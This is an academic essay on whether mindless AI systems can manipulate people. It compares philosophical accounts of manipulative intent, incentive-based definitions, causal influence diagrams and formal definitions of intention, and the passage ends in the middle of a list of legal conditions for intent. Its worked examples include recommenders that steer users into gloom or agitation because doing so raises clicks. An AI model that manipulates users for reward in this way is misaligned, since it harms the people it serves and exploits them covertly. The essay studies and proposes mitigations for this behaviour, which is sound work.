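# Manipulative intent in AI systems without mental states: incentive-based accounts

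## Why manipulation seems to need intent, and why that is a problem for AI

Manipulation is influence on a person that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Philosophers dispute what else it takes, but many hold that the manipulator must intend the influence. That condition fits human cases, such as a con artist or a sulking partner, but it is hard to apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Much of what AI systems do results from training rather than anyone's plan, and nobody has settled whether such systems can intend anything. Incentive-based accounts are one response. They ascribe manipulative intent to a system because its training rewarded influence over people, and they usually also require that the system reliably act on that incentive.

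Suppose a company runs a short-video app. Its engineers build a recommender, a program that picks the next clip for each user, and train it on watch time, which they consider a fair sign of interest. One user has just lost his job. He tends to stop scrolling at clips about betrayal and national decline, so the recommender shows him more of them, especially late at night, when he is slowest to close the app. Six months later he is gloomier, sleeps less, and opens the app whenever he has a free minute. Nobody at the company wanted or foresaw this, and nothing in the program's code refers to his mood.

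Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives a harsher hypothetical of the same kind. An engineer at Instagram measures interest by viewing time and clicks on advertisements, and the trained algorithm ends up pairing videos that urge insurrection with advertisements for guns, because both sympathisers and horrified viewers keep watching. The engineer meant to direct users to things that already interested them. If someone was manipulated, it is hard to name the person who did it, so it is also hard to treat "the algorithm manipulates people" as shorthand for "the people behind the algorithm manipulate people".

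What a machine learning system does can differ from what its engineers wrote, because they write a training objective and training produces the rule that selects the clips. The objective scores behaviour, using either a reward to raise, such as minutes watched, or a loss to lower, such as the error in predicting a click. The rule, called the policy, fixes an action for each situation the system can meet, such as which clip to show a user with a given history at a given hour. The policy depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which training changes over very many rounds so that the reward goes up or the loss comes down. Deployment is the use of the system on real people, and it can overlap with training, as when a recommender in service keeps adjusting to yesterday's clicks. Nothing in the procedure checks how a reward came about, so a minute watched out of dread adds as much to the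 score as a minute watched out of curiosity. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender that does best by steering users into a long video series, which they keep watching without any real interest because they are reluctant to waste the time already spent.

### Between coercion and rational persuasion

Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons that she can weigh. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes coercion as closing off someone's options until only one rational course remains. A great deal of everyday conduct falls between the two. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) opens with the example of Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons. He could instead charm her, exaggerate, nag, play on her guilt, make her doubt her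 own judgement or threaten to withdraw his friendship.

However, not every influence in this middle band seems manipulative. People dress up for job interviews, which gives the interviewer almost no evidence of what they are like on an ordinary day, and health campaigns show frightening pictures of the effects of smoking. Both influences are non-rational, but few people would call either manipulative. A definition therefore needs a further condition, and each of the usual candidates excludes some cases of manipulation. Defining manipulation as trickery, which leads people into faulty beliefs or emotions, seems to exclude nagging. Defining it as pressure that stops short of coercion excludes Iago, who ruins Othello with hints and a planted handkerchief. Defining it as hidden influence excludes peer pressure, since its targets almost certainly notice it.

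AI researchers still often define manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as an AI system's covert steering of a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective the user cannot see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts rational persuasion with influence that serves a goal without the target's full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers disagree about how to draw the line in practice. Both definitions include a goal or an objective but don't specify whose it must be, which is the central question for the video app.

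### Accounts that require a state of mind

The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that manipulation requires a "mens rea", the criminal-law term for a guilty mind. Jessica Pepp and colleagues, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), divide this requirement into a positive and a negative part. The manipulator intends to get another person to do something, and she shows too little concern for that person as an agent in how she goes about it. A salesman who wants a sale and is reckless about how he gets it meets both parts. On Baron's account, a manipulator need not regard what she is doing as manipulation, or even be aware of her intention.

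Intention is the obvious obstacle to calling software manipulative, but the lack of concern is also a problem. A rock has no concern for anyone, yet we wouldn't call it insufficiently concerned. As Pepp and colleagues observe, concern can only be insufficient in something that ought to have shown more of it, perhaps something with moral duties.

Kate Manne loosens the mental condition further with the case of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who, she thinks, pay her too little attention. Joan has no conscious intention of making them feel guilty, but Manne tells the story so that the gifts still come across as an attempt to do so. Manne concludes that Joan manipulates her relatives without consciously meaning to, and suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious plan can reject this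 verdict on Joan, but young children pose a problem for that view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they often behave in ways that look manipulative at an age when they can hardly form elaborate intentions, and a theory that implies they are incapable of manipulation seems mistaken.

Joan's case helps only a little with the recommender, because Manne removes awareness but keeps the motive. She thinks Joan's gifts would not be manipulative without some manipulative end, possibly an unconscious one, even if the relatives still felt manipulated. An unconscious motive is still a state of Joan's mind, so the case supports the view that intent can be unconscious, but not that it can exist without a mind.

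Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she is not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was influencing her. Covertness matters to them because people can take an influence into account when they know about it. They regard open temptation and open guilt trips mostly as failed attempts at covert influence, since they focus on the attempt to hide. The man with the video app has no idea why a given clip came up when it did and would have a hard time finding out, but nobody tried to hide it from him. The influence is covert and exploits a weakness, but under this definition it is not manipulation because nobody intended it.

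*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) bases its account of manipulation on trickery. Robert Noggle compares the manipulator to someone who adjusts another person's psychological levers, chiefly belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should follow what a person believes she has most reason to do, and emotions should be appropriate to the situation. Acting manipulatively means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal. Because people disagree about what is relevant or appropriate, Noggle uses the influencer's ideals. A person manipulates when she tries to make someone fall short of what she herself takes to be ideal for that person.

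Noggle gives two reasons for judging manipulation by the influencer's own view. First, a liar asserts what he himself does not believe, whether or not it is true, and manipulation ought to work the same way. Second, if the influencer's own view did not count, people would often manipulate without knowing it, so a moral rule against manipulation would forbid something they could not recognise themselves doing. Noggle accepts the awkward consequences. On this account, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate, though what he does may be worse than manipulation. A child who sulks while honestly believing that her troubles matter more than anyone else's does not manipulate either.

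The intent condition is hard to dismiss because the same technique can be manipulative in one case and not in another. A vivid description of starving children can be an honest appeal to sympathy or a way of playing on the emotions. Conditioning can be brainwashing or behaviour therapy that a patient has good reason to want. Noggle locates the difference in the direction in which the influencer means to move the other person. A list of inherently manipulative techniques would get one case in each pair wrong. If he is right, examining the recommender's methods cannot show whether it manipulates. One would have to know which state of mind it considers fitting for an unemployed man at midnight, and presumably it has no view on this. Without such a view, it has no intention to lead him astray, so by Noggle's test it does not manipulate him.

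Many people will find that verdict hard to accept, and the hypothetical does not need a sophisticated learning system. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes automated A/B testing, in which a tool shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors, measures which does better at something like generating traffic, and adopts that version. A designer who only wanted a good website can end up with a page full of deceptive design tricks. Visitors see the same page a cynical designer would have given them, and it affects what they buy in the same way.

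### Accounts that look at the influence alone

Other philosophers define manipulation by its effect on the person influenced. For Anne Barnhill, an influence is manipulation if it directly affects a person's beliefs, desires or emotions and makes them fall short of the ideals for such states, in a way that usually, or probably in the case at hand, is not in that person's interest. These ideals resemble Noggle's, but Barnhill's definition does not depend on the manipulator's opinion of them. She stays neutral on whether manipulation must be intentional, because she finds that people's intuitions differ.

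Allen Wood holds that manipulation influences choices in ways that "circumvent or subvert" people's rational decision-making and disrupt ways of choosing that they would endorse on clear reflection. This account does not require the source of the influence to have any mental state, so it allows for "manipulation without a manipulator", where no individual or group does the manipulating. Wood's examples are the capitalist market and advertising as an institution, both of which, he argues, encourage people to think narrowly about their own lives and the immediate future. Baron answers that it is a stretch to speak of the institution of advertising in this way when one could speak of advertisers. That reply is fair for advertising but, as Pepp and colleagues point out, it works less well for a whole economic system, because there is no obvious set of people to whom one could attribute the influence.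 The video app falls between these cases, since one could list the engineers responsible for it, but none of them intended the influence.

By Barnhill's or Wood's definition, the man with the app is plausibly a victim of manipulation, whether or not the recommender has a mind. He is more afraid than the evidence warrants, and his desire for one more clip overrides his judgement that he should be asleep.

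The trouble is that the same reasoning convicts bystanders. Pepp and colleagues imagine Daniel, who has left a destructive relationship that revolved around drink. While shopping he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, longing floods back, and he wants to buy alcohol. The stranger has directly affected Daniel's desires and emotions for the worse, and did so without passing through his reasoning. Nobody would say that the stranger manipulated him. One could insist that this is manipulation too, and accept a very wide use of the word, but then it no longer picks out anything that one could usefully guard against. Something has to connect the effect to its source in the right way. Intent makes that connection in the human cases, so whoever removes it owes a replacement. (Pepp and colleagues offer one, on which the tendency to influence people must help to explain why the behaviour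 occurs.)

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Each of these claims has something going for it:

1. Manipulation requires intent.
2. Intent requires mental states.
3. Some systems without mental states manipulate people.

Three claims cannot all be true: that manipulation requires intent, that intent requires a mind, and that some mindless AI systems manipulate. Any two can be true together, but the first two rule out the third. The third claim concerns systems that manipulate in their own right. When a swindler uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, a mindless tool takes part in manipulation, but this is consistent with the first two claims because the swindler supplies the intent.

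Wood, Michael Klenk, and Pepp and colleagues in the proposal just mentioned all deny that manipulation requires intent. Klenk replaces intent with a kind of carelessness. Barnhill's definition is compatible with denying the requirement but doesn't entail it. All of these accounts have to deal with Daniel's stranger.

Theorists who keep a strict mental condition, as Noggle does, must deny that mindless systems manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two suggestions for softening this denial, that technologies manipulate in a looser sense of the word or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like". It also describes a weaker condition that applies to the designer instead, so that an algorithm counts as manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour. These proposals preserve the ordinary concept of manipulation. But a looser sense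 of the word still needs rules for telling the recommender apart from Daniel's stranger, and a condition based on the designer's negligence does not cover cases where the designer took every reasonable care and the system still went wrong.

On incentive-based accounts, manipulation is purposeful, but intent does not require mental states. Proponents try to locate the purpose somewhere other than in a mind. Formal work on AI already contains definitions of intent they could use. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classes one of these, by Ward and colleagues, as "behavioral rather than mentalistic". Proponents must still show that what such definitions capture deserves to be called intent, and that it distinguishes Joan from the stranger in the shop, as intent did.

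Another option is to credit AI systems with minds, in which case they might manipulate in the same sense as people do. Whether any of them has intentions is disputed, and *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with the attempts to teach language to apes, urges caution about mental vocabulary. Its example is deception, which requires more than a false statement. The deceiver must also privately keep an accurate picture of how things are, and experimenters have to show that it does. Even someone convinced that the most capable chatbots have beliefs and aims would probably not attribute them to an A/B test, so the three claims would still conflict in that case.

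### Whose intent?

Arguments about whether the recommender "meant" to hook its user easily become confused, because a system's "intent" can refer to three different things. The first is the designer's aim. The engineers of the video app wanted to match people with clips they would like, which one could learn by asking them or reading their memos. The second is the system's own aim, if it has one, meaning some outcome that its policy selects actions to bring about. The engineers' memos are not evidence of that aim. The third is the direction in which training pushes the system, which is toward whatever behaviour earns more reward. In the video app, training pushes toward more minutes of viewing, and therefore toward gloom if gloom keeps this viewer watching.

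A propagandist may build a bot to mislead voters but train it so badly that it produces gibberish. The bot's conduct is then not manipulative, even though its designer's aim was. The video app's designers have no such aim, yet training still pushes the app toward a harmful influence. The objective alone does not always show what training pushes a system toward. Language models trained to imitate internet text seem to pick up the manipulative behaviour in it, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that one has to examine the whole training set-up, including the data.

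Training can also create an incentive for an outcome without producing a policy that pursues it. There may be too little data or training, the system may not be capable enough, or training may settle on a policy that small changes can't improve, even though a very different policy would score higher. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues distinguish having an incentive to influence people from reliably acting on it, and use the word "intent" to mark the difference. They add that they are not using the word to make a claim about minds or to relieve designers of responsibility.

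## Incentive: when a training objective rewards changing a person

In Carroll and colleagues' informal sense, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward, or lowers the loss, it receives in training. The video app has an incentive to show its user gloomy clips at midnight because doing so adds minutes to its score. This is true whatever the engineers hoped for and whatever the recommender might believe or want. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, see this as an advantage, because incentives capture some of the main forces on a system's behaviour and one can study them without fully understanding what goes on inside it.

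Carroll and colleagues describe four axes on which notions of AI manipulation can differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A definition may require that training rewards changing people (incentives), that the influence is part of a systematic pattern aimed at some result (intent), that the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her (covertness), that she ends up worse off (harm), or some combination of these. The definition by Susser and colleagues, for instance, combines intent with covertness.

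Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a combination of their own, because each axis has its own difficulties. They suspect that manipulation has to be covert, arguing that an influence someone knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she rejects it. That seems too quick, since a person can resent a friend's nagging and still have plenty of options. It is also unclear what she has to be unaware of for an influence to be covert. Hardly any user knows how a recommender picks its posts or how its makers trained it, so if ignorance of either is enough, nearly every recommender is covert.

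Judging whether a recommender has harmed a person requires comparing her with how she would otherwise have been. If the comparison is with her earlier self, every change is suspect, including what she learns from reading the news. Comparing her with a life without the recommender requires deciding what she would have had instead, perhaps a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all.

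The video app plausibly meets every condition except intent, and an incentive-based account starts its search for intent from the incentive.

### Reading benefit off the objective

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, had already built something like an incentive into a definition of manipulation. They consider systems that act only by producing text. They count such a system's message as manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, and if the response has one of three causes: the message bypassed her rational deliberation, it put her in a faulty mental state, or it put her under pressure because the system would penalize her for not doing what it told her. They leave out intent because they thought it unclear whether existing systems had any and knew of no mathematical definition of it, whereas formal work on incentives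 had made some progress.

Definitions of human manipulation don't usually require that the manipulator benefit, partly because it can be hard to say what a human manipulator gains. Kenton and colleagues point out that for a trained system, one often has the objective function and can check whether the person's response served it.

Requiring that manipulation benefit the system distinguishes it from error. Suppose a chatbot gives someone a false reason to cancel a holiday. The false reason is a mistake if her cancelling doesn't affect any score, but part of a systematic pattern if training rewards cancellations. The distinction is also useful in practice, because designers control what benefits the system and may be able to prevent manipulation by changing it. Errors have many causes, including chance, so nobody can expect to eliminate them all.

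The resulting definition is broad enough to cover frightening pictures of the effects of smoking, and jokes that work by briefly making the listener believe something false. Kenton and colleagues concede that this is a drawback, but for safety purposes they would rather know about all such influence, even when it benefits people.

Carroll and colleagues object to judging benefit by the training objective alone, citing a language model that learned manipulation from internet text. The loss in such training depends on how well the model predicts the next word of existing text. If the text includes a swindler's letters, the model lowers its loss by learning to write like a swindler. But nobody responds to the model's output during this training, so people's responses cannot affect the loss. When the model later talks a pensioner out of her savings, her response does not lower the loss either,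 and under the definition with the benefit condition the episode would have to count as an error.

Training can reward manipulative output, as with the swindler's letters, or a change in the person, as with the video app. An account of manipulative intent needs the second kind of reward, because otherwise fooling the person doesn't increase the reward.

Kenton and colleagues do recognise that factors other than the objective matter. The same paper lists data and the training process among the sources of designers' mistakes. In one example, people can interrupt and override an agent. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from reward, produces a policy that ignores the possibility of interruption, while SARSA, a closely related algorithm, does not. This difference comes from the choice of algorithm and can't be found by reading the reward function.

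### A choice between two posts

A small made-up case illustrates the formal work on incentives. A recommender shows each user two posts and earns one point for every click. All users arrive calm. The recommender chooses only the first post, which is either neutral or provocative. Users click the neutral post with probability 0.5, and it leaves 10% of them agitated. They click the provocative post with probability 0.4, and it leaves 80% of them agitated. The second post is always the same, and 70% of agitated users click it, compared with 30% of calm users.

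The probability of a click on the next post is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34 after the neutral post and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 after the provocative one.

| First post | Click on first post | Users left agitated | Click on next post | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 10% | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Provocative | 0.4 | 80% | 0.62 | 1.02 |

If training rewards only the click on the first post, the neutral post scores higher (0.5 to 0.4). If training rewards both clicks, the provocative post scores higher (1.02 to 0.84). Only the time horizon of the objective differs between the two cases.

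Designers can also adjust the horizon by multiplying later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1. In this case the provocative post scores higher once the factor exceeds about 0.36, so the second click only has to count for just over a third as much as the first.

Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender cannot get anyone addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps can change a user gradually. Shortening the horizon may not prevent this, because engineers also shape the system when they retrain it and adjust its settings. If they keep whichever version brings in more clicks over a month, their selection can favour long-term influence even though each version learned from single clicks.

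### Drawing the decision

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision, the variables it affects and the utility that scores it. People first used influence diagrams to help them make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses them to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems from their objectives and environments.

In a diagram of the two-post case, a square represents the decision, which is the choice of first post. Two diamonds represent the utility, one for each click, since the recommender's score is the sum of the two. Circles represent the other variables that matter, here only the user's mood after the first post. An arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly affects, so the post has arrows to the first click and the mood, and the mood has an arrow to the second click. The arrows may not form a loop, and none may leave a utility node.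 An arrow into the decision would represent information the recommender has when it chooses, such as a record of past clicks.

The drawing shows which variables affect which, but not by how much. A full model also needs a rule for how each variable depends on the variables with arrows into it, allowing for chance. In the example, the percentages give these rules. Only the decision has no rule until a policy supplies one. Given a policy, one can calculate the expected clicks, and also the clicks that would have followed if some variable had taken a different value.

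### An incentive to control a variable

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive in these terms. There is one on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid pa^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid pa^D\,]$$

The right-hand side is the expected utility of a system that follows the optimal policy, given $pa^D$, the information it has when it decides. The left-hand side is a nested counterfactual, a what-if question inside another. The inner question is what value $X$ would have had if the system had made some other decision $d$. This value is written $X_d$. The outer question is what utility the system would get if it still followed its optimal policy but $X$ took the value $X_d$. If the two sides differ, the system's influence on $X$ affects its expected utility.

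Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give an earlier version of the definition in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, which states explicitly that one such alternative decision is enough, in some situation that can actually arise. Their example is a lecturer who could put a lecture online, which may affect test results both directly and through attendance. To isolate the effect of attendance, they consider the results students would get if the lecture stayed offline but attendance was what it would have been with the lecture online.

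In the two-post case, the optimal policy is to show the provocative post, which yields 1.02 expected clicks. If mood instead followed the distribution that the neutral post would have produced, with 10% of users agitated, the provocative post would yield only 0.74. The probability of the first click would stay at 0.4, but the probability of the second would fall from 0.62 to 0.34. Because the total changes, there is an instrumental control incentive on mood. The provocative post does better than the neutral one because the 0.28 expected clicks it gains through mood exceed the 0.10 it loses on the first click, for a net gain of 0.18.

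Under this definition, a system has an instrumental control incentive on something only if influencing it would help the system and the system is able to influence it. In older work, a system had an incentive on anything it would benefit from setting at will. Carey and colleagues observe that a chess program would then always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way of causing it. The recommender would do better with users who arrived agitated, but it has no instrumental control incentive on their mood on arrival, because nothing it does can affect that mood.

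One can often test for this kind of incentive without numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when the arrows lead from the decision to that variable and on to a utility node. In the example, the path runs from post to mood to second click.

One direction of the proof has two cases. If no path leads from the decision to the variable, changing the decision does not change the variable. If no path leads from the variable to the utility, changing the variable does not change the utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal. For the other direction, the proof takes any diagram with a path from the decision through the variable to the utility and constructs a model in which the incentive exists. The decision is 0 or 1, and each later variable on the path copies the one before it, so choosing 1 gives a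 utility of 1. Holding the variable at the value it would have had under 0 lowers the utility to 0.

With a one-step objective, the second click is not a utility node, so the path through mood no longer reaches the score and the incentive to change mood disappears.

### Scoring a user who has not changed

A one-step objective is a crude solution if the aim is to serve people well over a longer period, so Carey and colleagues look for a less drastic one. The incentive exists only if posts change users and the changed users determine the score. They see little prospect of altering the first condition, so they alter the score. The new score replaces real clicks with the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions.

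In the example, the original user is calm, and calm users click the second post with probability 0.3. The neutral post therefore scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the provocative post scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Agitating the user no longer raises the score. The recommender still has an incentive to find posts that the original user would click, so it remains useful.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this into a general method. They call part of a system's environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs may be an example. Their objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part. The simplest way to do this is to freeze the user's original preferences. A more principled way is to estimate how those preferences would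 have developed under a trusted default policy. If the default is to show the neutral post, the second click is worth 0.34 whatever the recommender does, so the neutral post scores 0.84 and the other post 0.74. The margin is the same as before and comes entirely from the first click.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe an agent on its way to an ice cream. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a man is standing in the path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short way. Under an objective that treats his position as fixed, pushing him gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If he ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. The method keeps the agent from using him as a means, but it doesn't stop the agent from benefiting when he is already out of the path.

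Carroll and colleagues describe methods of this kind as hiding an incentive, because the system optimises against a deliberately inaccurate model of the world. That seems fair, since agitated users still click more in reality, and a company that depends on clicks for revenue still earns more from them.

The redesign also requires the model to predict what the original user would click, without including the effect of the posts she has seen since. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own. Carey and colleagues warn that removing the incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable can act as its proxy. If the score ignored mood but rewarded return visits, and agitated people returned more often, training would still favour provocation.

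*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) proposes scoring the clicks that users would make if they had seen inert posts, which don't change their preferences. But nobody can observe what a user who saw the provocative post would have clicked if her preferences had not changed, and experiments can't determine this without further assumptions. Carey does point to work that infers users' hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour.

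Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, raise a different objection, which is that people change for their own reasons. Someone who became interested in politics would still see few political posts, because the score would still be based on her old preferences. To update the model, designers would have to distinguish natural changes of interest from those the recommender caused, which they don't yet know how to do well.

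Even with a perfect model, side effects would remain. If the example changed only so that users clicked the provocative post with probability 0.6, that post would beat the neutral one by 0.9 to 0.8 when scored on the unchanged user, only because more people click it. The recommender would show it and leave 80% of users agitated, despite having no incentive to change their mood.

The method is safe only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already live with pressure from many directions. But in their simulation of a recommender, users' preferences drifted even when the recommendations were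 random.

An incentive-based account implies that the agitated users in the altered example were harmed but not manipulated. This is defensible because their agitation does not raise the score, so it resembles the longing that the stranger in the shop stirred up in Daniel more than the guilt that Joan's gifts produced. A designer who cares about users' moods will still want to prevent it. One option is to penalise the recommender for moving mood away from a baseline. As Carey notes, this creates an instrumental control incentive on mood where there was none, because the recommender now scores better by keeping mood at the baseline.

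### What the diagram leaves open

An incentive to control someone's state of mind need not be sinister. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that orders maths exercises to improve learning. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without it. Something other than the incentive must distinguish it from a manipulative recommender, perhaps harm or how the change comes about.

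A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, given the right numbers. If both posts left 10% of users agitated, holding mood at its value under the other post would change nothing, and there would be no incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results don't show the relative strength of incentives either. Strength can decide the outcome. In the original example, the provocative post brings more expected clicks than the neutral post only if it agitates more than 35% of users. At 30%, it brings 0.82 expected clicks, compared with 0.84 for the neutral post.

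Even then, the formula yields an instrumental control incentive on mood. The optimal policy is now to show the neutral post, which leaves people calm. If users shown that post somehow had the mood of users who had seen the provocative one, expected clicks would rise from 0.84 to 0.92. Because the two figures differ, the condition holds. An instrumental control incentive on a variable means that influence through that variable affects the score. It doesn't mean that the objective favours a manipulative policy. Showing that requires comparing the policies themselves.

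Whether we find an incentive to change users also depends on which variables we include in the diagram. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. They are identical in a diagram that contains only recorded behaviour, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Explaining this difference requires a variable for users' interests, which the recommender never observes. Recommendations can change those interests, so adding the variable creates a path from recommendation to interests to reward. Without it, the diagram cannot represent an incentive to change what users care about.

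Carey describes a more troubling case, where the answer depends on how one draws the agent's boundary. A Q-learner estimates the total reward that each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. In the two-post case, it would learn estimates of 0.84 and 1.02. If the diagram treats the whole learner as an agent that maximises clicks, there is a path to its utility through mood. If the diagram instead treats only the part that picks the larger estimate as the agent, with the estimate as its utility, no path to the utility runs through mood, and the users' agitation becomes a mere side-effect. The program and its effects on users are the same under both descriptions.

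This is a problem for inferring intent from incentives, since a system's intent should not depend on how somebody chose to draw the diagram. The best reply is probably that the diagram should follow the training. Clicks raised one estimate above the other, so clicks belong in the utility node. That reply works for a Q-learner with a known reward, but it helps less when it is unclear what the variables should be. Carroll and colleagues point out that there may be no clean boundary between a person's beliefs and her preferences, and that a system may represent the world in terms that match no human concept. Everitt and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic about identifying the arrows, because many causal relationships follow directly from how designers build a system and its objective.

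Even if the diagram is right and the incentive is strong, the system may not act on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that tampering with users is "learnable" when influencing them increases the expected reward. They expect advanced systems to learn it, but they treat learnability as necessary for tampering, not sufficient. Finding out whether a particular recommender tampers requires examining its actual policy, for example in a simulation.

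Behaviour that looks manipulative can also occur without any incentive. Carroll and colleagues observe that an untrained system with random settings could, by a very unlikely chance, show any degree of manipulative behaviour. A more ordinary example is a recommender that chooses between the two posts by tossing a coin. It would leave 45% of its users agitated on average, though no reward had shaped its choices. An incentive-based account can class this with Daniel's stranger, as an effect without a purpose. Carroll and colleagues conclude that incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, but they expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice.

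Exploration is harder to classify. During training, systems often try random actions to find out what reward they earn, and the recommender may show its first provocative post this way. The objective rewards the post, and the influence is covert and harmful. Farquhar and colleagues assume that an agent influences something intentionally if it has an incentive to influence it and does so. Taken literally, this would make the post's influence intentional. Carroll and colleagues consider such influence accidental, which seems right because the reward played no part in the choice of that post.

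## Intention: acting for the sake of the influence

Carroll and colleagues require intent as well as incentive, partly to exclude accidents during exploration. A definition that required only incentive, covertness and harm would count such accidents as manipulation. In their account, a system has intent to perform a behaviour if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective.

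The weak point is the phrase "can be understood as", because on a generous enough reading even a river can be understood as planning its route to the sea. If the phrase means instead that the system actually plans, someone has to find that planning inside it, and in many trained systems it is unclear what to look for. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and report no consensus on how to resolve it. Two years later, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) noted that Shoham and Leyton-Brown, in their book on multi-agent systems, had called the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell", and it still described an agreed definition as an open problem.

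Several researchers have tried to define intention anyway. Most of their definitions compare what an agent did with what it would have done if its action had made no difference to the result, so they don't require anyone to find a planning process.

### Preferring an action for its effects

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, model an agent that assigns probabilities to how the world might work and utilities to possible outcomes. The agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to bring more utility. A person who has an epileptic seizure had no alternative, so they did not intend it. Similarly, if a recommender's utility depends only on clicks, and it shows a provocative post as an experiment while estimating that a neutral one would get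 more clicks, it does not intend to show the provocative post.

People who intend an action don't intend everything that follows from it. Under the second definition, an agent intends to affect a variable if some other action would be at least as good when the variable is guaranteed to take the value that the agent's action gives it. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would not plant the bomb, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. Sibella's fate makes no difference to his decision. If Louis instead wanted both of them dead, and either death were reason enough to plant the bomb, guaranteeing only one death would not change his decision. The definition therefore also covers a variable that belongs to a set of outcomes that would remove the reason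 to act if all were guaranteed, as long as no smaller part of the set would do so.

Under a third definition, an agent intends to bring about a particular outcome if it intends to affect the variable, thinks the outcome possible, and expects no other possible value of the variable to be better. A surgeon whose patient dies during a risky lung operation therefore did not intend his death, even though she intended to affect whether he lived, because she expected his survival to be better.

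Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on which alternatives one compares. In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a young man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend over one that pays the same and would please his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job, since he would earn the money either way. They let the modeller choose the alternatives, but suggest starting with the default, such as doing nothing, and sometimes adding what society regards as the moral choice.

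The choice of variables also affects what counts as intended. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit a man and stop. If the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, the bystander intends the hit but not the death, because only the impact is needed to stop the trolley. If a single variable covers both, he intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and say that the single variable suits a bystander who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

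The same issue arises for the two posts. Suppose agitation consists of heightened attention, which leads to clicks, and distress, which does not. In a model that separates them, the recommender intends the attention but not the distress. A company could then clear its recommender of intending distress just by drawing a more detailed diagram. Preventing this requires a reason to treat attention and distress as one thing, for instance that no post available to the recommender produces one without the other.

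### Definitions from criminal law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, works from legal sources. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. Free agency: the agent could have acted otherwise.
2. Knowledge: it is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. Foreseeable causality: by its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
4. Aim: it aims at or desires the result, or some alternative was, by its own estimate, less likely to cause it.

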